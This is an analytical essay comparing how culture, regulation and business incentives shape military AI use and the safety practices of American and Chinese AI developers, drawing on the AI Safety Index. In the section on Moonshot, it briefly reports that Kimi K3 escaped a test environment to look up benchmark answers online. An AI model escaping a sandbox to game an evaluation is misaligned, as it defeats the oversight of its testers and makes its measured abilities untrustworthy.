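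*How Culture Will Impact the AI Race*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that Western armed forces are likely to gain more from AI than Chinese ones because of their culture. It claims that Western forces reward initiative, so junior officers can act on what AI finds without waiting for permission, while Chinese forces punish people who depart from a plan, even for a good reason. The article cites Ukrainian units that improvised with drones faster than their Russian opponents, and Western reports that Chinese units follow a script even in exercises meant to be chaotic.

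The article has no data and concedes that these patterns are broad and can change. Its Ukrainian example also weakens the claim about deep culture. Ukraine inherited a Soviet military tradition too, but the article credits NATO training with changing how Ukrainian forces fight. If advisers can teach initiative within a few years, it is an organisational habit rather than a trait of a civilisation. And if a Chinese officer risks his career by departing from a plan, then obedience is a response to incentives.

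Even if the description is right, we cannot predict from it how China will use AI. A force that distrusts its junior officers might require senior approval for every decision involving a machine. Or it might give machines more freedom than its officers, because software does not disobey out of ambition or fear. Some of the Chinese writers in Puranen and Kukkola's study imagine commanders setting broad goals while machines do most of the fighting.

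A simple calculation suggests when culture should matter. Suppose a ship's crew can let its air defences fire automatically or require human approval. Let *d* be the added chance of losing the ship while the crew waits for approval, and *L* the cost of that loss. Let *m* be the added chance that automatic fire hits the wrong target, and *F* how bad the navy considers such a mistake. Automatic fire is worthwhile if

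*dL* > *mF*.

For example, two navies might both put the loss of a ship (*L*) at 100 and the chance of a mistake (*m*) at 1%. If the first puts the harm from a mistake (*F*) at 200 and the second at 1,000, their expected losses from a mistake are 2 and 10. If waiting adds a 5% chance of losing the ship, the expected loss from waiting is 5, and only the first navy chooses automatic fire. If faster missiles raise that chance to 20%, the expected loss is 20, and both navies do.

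Differences in use should therefore be largest when there is time to think, such as in planning a strike, and smallest in defence against fast attacks. Air defence seems to fit this pattern. Bode and colleagues describe operators who often have little time to veto a target, and the United States cites its Phalanx and Aegis systems as examples of appropriate human control. Even *F* is not purely cultural, since a navy may fear courts or voters more than it dislikes the mistake itself.

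### What command practice would show

Researchers could test whether culture determines how militaries use AI by giving officers from several countries the same AI system and the same scenarios. They would record who had to approve a strike, how often officers rejected the system's advice, and how long they waited for orders, then repeat the test with less time available. If culture determines use, the officers should differ most when they have more time, and the differences should match what their armies did before they had AI.

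Comparing China with Taiwan would also help, because the Cipher Brief article attributes Chinese caution to both old social norms and the political system. Taiwan's officers share many of those norms but do not serve under the Communist Party. If they used their discretion freely and Chinese officers did not, politics would be the better explanation. Records of what happens to officers who depart from a plan and fail would show how much of the caution comes from fear of punishment.

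Secrecy prevents most of these tests. Armed forces seldom publish their rules on who may approve an AI-assisted strike, and a phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" could cover very different practices. Bode and colleagues found little public information on whether the Chinese military was preparing its own limits on fully autonomous weapons. According to the Russian journal's study, open sources cover commercial AI much better than military AI, so its comparison relies largely on doctrine, procurement and published tests.

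Even after an attack, it can be impossible to tell whether a person chose the target. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive said the weapon cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, and Bode and colleagues say it is hard to verify which of the weapon's modes the fighters' opponents used. This uncertainty remains in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign document, says autonomous weapons are already deployed in Ukraine, whereas IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence yet that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons.

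China's use of AI in war is the hardest to predict because the country has not fought a large war since 1979. Outsiders can judge how its officers might use AI only from exercises, and the Chinese military decides which exercises they see.

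## AI developers: differences within and between countries

Companies publish much more about their AI than armed forces do, so outsiders can test the cultural explanation on AI developers. It predicts that a developer will mostly resemble others from its own country rather than foreign companies in a similar market position.

### Dividing the variance

Suppose a researcher has a safety score for each company. The variance of the scores measures how far they spread around their average. Part of the spread comes from differences between countries' averages, and the rest from differences among companies inside each country. Write *x* for a company's score, *m* for the average of all the companies, *m<sub>c</sub>* for the average in country *c*, and *n<sub>c</sub>* for the number of companies there. The share of the variance between countries is

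Σ *n<sub>c</sub>*(*m<sub>c</sub>* − *m*)² / Σ (*x* − *m*)².

Suppose three companies in one country score 80, 50 and 20, and three in another score 60, 40 and 20. The countries' averages are 50 and 40, and the overall average is 45. Each country's average is 5 points from the overall average, so the top of the fraction is 6 × 5² = 150. The bottom is the sum of every company's squared distance from 45, which is 2,750. The share is therefore about 5%, and knowing a company's country would barely help predict its score. If the scores were 80, 78 and 76 in one country and 30, 28 and 26 in the other, the share would be over 99%.

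Small groups also differ by chance. If someone sorted *N* companies into *k* groups at random, the share of the variance between groups would average (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is 20% for two groups of three. The 5% in the example is lower than random grouping would usually produce.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment (tests for dangerous abilities), current harms (benchmark results, incidents, privacy and military use), safety frameworks (published plans for managing severe risks), existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance (including whistleblower protection) and information sharing (including how companies lobby on safety laws). Seven outside experts graded the companies from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), using evidence gathered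 up to June 3, 2026.

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic (US)** | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| **OpenAI (US)** | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| **Google DeepMind (US)** | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| **Meta (US)** | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
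| **Z.ai (China)** | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud (China)** | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| **xAI (US)** | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| **DeepSeek (China)** | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| **Mistral (France)** | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. By the formula, the difference between the two countries accounts for 2.04/4.72, or 43%, of the variance among these eight companies. This excludes Mistral, because variation among French companies cannot be measured from one company.

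That is well above the 14% average for random groups of five and three, but it could still be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to pick three of the eight companies, five (9%) would give a share at least as large. The result also depends heavily on xAI, and the share rises to 74% without it.

Almost all of the within-country variance in scores comes from differences among American companies. The Chinese companies' scores are close together, which could reflect a common culture, but these companies also share a regulator, and their scores are so near the bottom of the scale that they have little room to differ.

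Converting the letter grades into numbers gives a rough share for each area:

| Area | Variance between the United States and China |
|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | 73% |
| **Safety frameworks** | 67% |
| **Information sharing** | 44% |
| **Governance** | 41% |
| **Existential safety** | 35% |
| **Current harms** | Less than 1% |

Country makes the most difference to scores where the experts relied on what companies had published about their own procedures. It makes little difference to scores for current harms, which the institute describes as covering demonstrated outcomes. A Chinese developer may test its models and send the results to a regulator instead of publishing them, in which case the Index would wrongly record a lack of testing. But the results for current harms may make Chinese companies look better than they are, since American lawsuits and newspapers reveal many incidents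 that might stay hidden in China.

### Disclosure and the evaluators' values

The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest overall scores. Among the same eight companies, whether a company answered accounts for 54% of the variance in scores, more than its country does. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it lets a company describe practices it has not made public. But careful companies may be more willing to answer, so the pattern does not prove that the scores reward openness alone. The institute accepts that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

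The evaluators' values also affect the scores. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and one of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until scientists agree that this can be done safely. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and only one of the seven works in China. The institute gave them summaries of Chinese law to help them judge Chinese companies fairly, and noted that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect that law rather than the companies' own initiative. These ratings therefore cannot serve as independent evidence of the companies' culture.

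Mistral objected that the Index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Like the three Chinese companies, Mistral publishes the weights of its models. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have the weights. Mistral's objection therefore has some merit, although releasing weights did not prevent it from publishing a safety framework or answering the survey.

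Mistral is the only non-Chinese company in the Index that releases open models, and it scored below all three Chinese companies. One such case is too few to tell how much of the gap between American and Chinese companies comes from their countries and how much from their business models.

Changes over time are harder to attribute to national culture. The previous December, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By July, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. xAI's fall may be partly due to the Index's new indicators for safety incidents and military use. Reviewers also criticised xAI over the Grok image scandal, and for the first time, it did not answer the survey. Meta's rise followed a change of leadership, after which reviewers noticed that the company took the risks of advanced AI more seriously.

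### Anthropic, Meta and the promise to stop

The scores of Anthropic and Meta, both American companies, differ by more than the two countries' averages do. Reviewers found Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds, an officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports. They praised Meta's analysis of the ways severe harm could occur but found its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Meta does not disclose its thresholds, and its framework gives the board no power over model releases.

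The two companies also differ in what they tell the public about how their models are meant to behave. Anthropic publishes a long account of the values it wants its model Claude to have and the standing instructions it gives it. Meta had published neither by June 2026, although it promised in its framework to specify its models' intended behaviour, including accepting shutdown.

Yet both companies weakened the same promise. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the third version of its policy, it will only consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary system that has begun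 to erode before governments have replaced it.

Competition explains this shared retreat better than American culture does. In the race model, a company that stops alone gives up the lead and reduces the danger only a little. However, the leading American companies are also one another's closest rivals, so nationality and market position both predict that they will act alike. A foreign frontier company that kept an unconditional pledge would help distinguish the two explanations, but none of the four foreign companies in the Index has published a framework that could contain such a pledge.

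### Who kept the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced signatories from the United States, China and the Middle East, including Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. The companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks were intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. More Chinese companies had joined by February 2025, when MLex (2025) reported that signatories should present their work in time for the Paris summit.

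The Index shows what the nine developers had done by June 2026:

| | Signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI** | Yes | Yes |
| **Z.ai, Mistral** | Yes | No |
| **Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek** | No | No |

All five American companies published a framework and none of the others did. Shared culture seems an unlikely explanation for this apparent national difference, because a Chinese company and a French one both broke the same promise to publish. The American companies published and expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, and California's law now gives large developers a legal reason to publish them.

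Publishing a framework is also weak evidence of its quality. xAI has one, but reviewers found that it names nobody with the authority to act on it, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A researcher who counted published frameworks would rate xAI much safer than Z.ai, but Z.ai's overall score is slightly higher.

Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Zhang's signature counts against the idea that Chinese business leaders are indifferent to extreme risks, though signing required little of him, and Z.ai received an F for existential safety.

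### Why Moonshot removed hacking material

Moonshot, a Beijing developer outside the Index, gave up something more substantial. Before releasing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from two stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes a test of the effect. The model received a program's source code and a short hint about a flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version.

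The cut was modest, removing about a sixth of the improvement over Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. It also seems to have done little commercial damage. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of ordinary coding work, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

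Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi would have beaten that score if Moonshot had not curbed its hacking ability. The results fit a limited version of Moonshot's aim, since it avoided setting a new record for open models on this test but still released one that is very good at hacking.

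State pressure is an obvious explanation. On October 16, a week before Moonshot announced the model, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls that included a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent also reduced its new model's hacking functions, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

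Moonshot may not have been responding to the ministry's proposal. It had to change the training data, train the model and compare it with an uncut version, which probably took longer than a week. It may have known about the proposal in advance, but it also had earlier reasons to act. In July the White House accused it of using banned chips. In August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers had also found that K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks. Z.ai had carried out security reviews before releasing a model in August, two months before the ministry's proposal.

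Moonshot's business model gave it a further reason to accept a small loss of hacking ability in its model. ChinaTalk describes openness as the way Chinese companies have won trust and users abroad, at some cost in revenue. The ministry's draft would restrict exports of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's has nearly 3 trillion. But The Straits Times reports that in the same draft the ministry promises easier licensing for open-source technology. Beijing might withdraw that easier treatment if criminals used Moonshot's model for a major attack, so making the model slightly worse at hacking could help protect the whole business.

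American developers responded to the same danger differently. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Mythos. A company that runs a model on its own computers can choose its customers and withdraw access later, but one that publishes the weights cannot, so it has to remove dangerous skills beforehand or withhold the weights. Because the choice of method follows from how a company distributes its models, a Chinese developer that kept its weights private would probably do as Anthropic did. Alibaba has moved in that direction by withholding its weights.

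### Founders, lawsuits and the Pentagon

If nationality explains only part of the difference between companies, the beliefs of founders and staff may explain some of the rest. Twomey argued that an army can maintain one set of beliefs by choosing whom to train and promote. A company can do the same through hiring, and people who worry about AI risk can choose to work where others share that worry. Strong company cultures would explain why American developers differ so much from one another.

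Founders' public statements are a poor guide to their companies' culture. Elon Musk supported a strict California bill on AI safety, but reviewers found xAI largely silent on policy and gave it an F overall. They also contrasted the concern that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expresses in public with the conduct of its parent company, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Mistral's conduct does match its leaders' statements, since they play down extreme risks and the company does little about them.

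Liability cannot explain the differences among American companies, because companies that face the same courts received grades from B- to F for current harms. It should still push them towards caution. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and a jury finding on children's safety cost Meta $375 million. But liability may also discourage disclosure, because a published risk report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies also respond differently to the same reporting laws. Anthropic has published procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, while OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

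Revenue and investors explain changes that many companies made at around the same time. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped bans on military use of their models. xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work, in two countries with different military traditions. Governments had become valuable customers, and a company that refused military work would leave the contracts to its rivals.

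Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best example of a developer acting against that incentive. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused because it did not want them used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that an appeals court upheld the designation, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation.

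Giving up a contract is better evidence of a company's beliefs than publishing a framework. Anthropic may have expected that a reputation for keeping limits could attract customers and staff, but it could not have known that this would cover the loss. The limits were narrow. Anthropic had sought military work, and reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model there, but that such use would not cross the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

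The American company that defied its government and the Chinese companies that obeyed theirs faced different demands. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up its own safeguards, while Beijing wanted a dangerous ability reduced, which required little sacrifice from Moonshot. Anthropic could also sue, whereas a Chinese service that breaks binding AI rules can face fines of up to 5% of turnover, suspension or the loss of its licence. To show that culture makes Chinese companies more obedient, a researcher would need cases in which companies in both countries received similar demands and faced similar penalties for refusing.

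### Conviction or regulatory capture

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause.

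Calls like these look like regulatory capture to critics such as Sacks. A hypothetical compulsory audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion, but 10% from one earning $100 million. A pause could also preserve the leader's position, letting it keep selling the best model without paying to develop the next one.

Lawmakers can answer the first objection by exempting smaller companies, as California does from most of its law. The companies' lobbying is better evidence against the general charge that strict rules help the leading companies. If they reliably did, all the leaders should want them. Anthropic has generally supported safety laws, but reviewers described OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile. OpenAI opposed the California bill that became law in 2025 and changed its position on the Illinois bill within a month. These companies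 are in similar market positions, so either they disagree about what is profitable or something besides profit influences at least one of them.

The employees' interests are mixed. Many of them probably own shares or options that would lose value if development slowed, and employees of rival companies cannot all gain from a rule that favours one employer. Capture therefore explains their letter less well than it explains a chief executive's speech. But they gave up little by signing the letter, which asked the government, rather than their own employers, to act. Some may also hope that slower development would protect their jobs from the systems they are building.

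The companies attached many conditions to their own calls for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that a pause would begin only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first. In a trust dilemma, a company that sincerely wanted to stop would take this position, but so could a company that wanted credit for offering a pause it never expected to make.

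A company that wants a pause has a reason to make the conditions achievable, by paying for verification tools, admitting inspectors and saying in advance what would trigger a stop, while one that wants only the credit has a reason to leave them vague. The institute found in July that the proposals did not say what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Amodei's November plan was more specific because it included a fixed waiting period between models. The employees had asked for tools that would make such a wait enforceable between countries. Willingness to help build those tools would be better evidence that a company wants a pause than another call to slow down.
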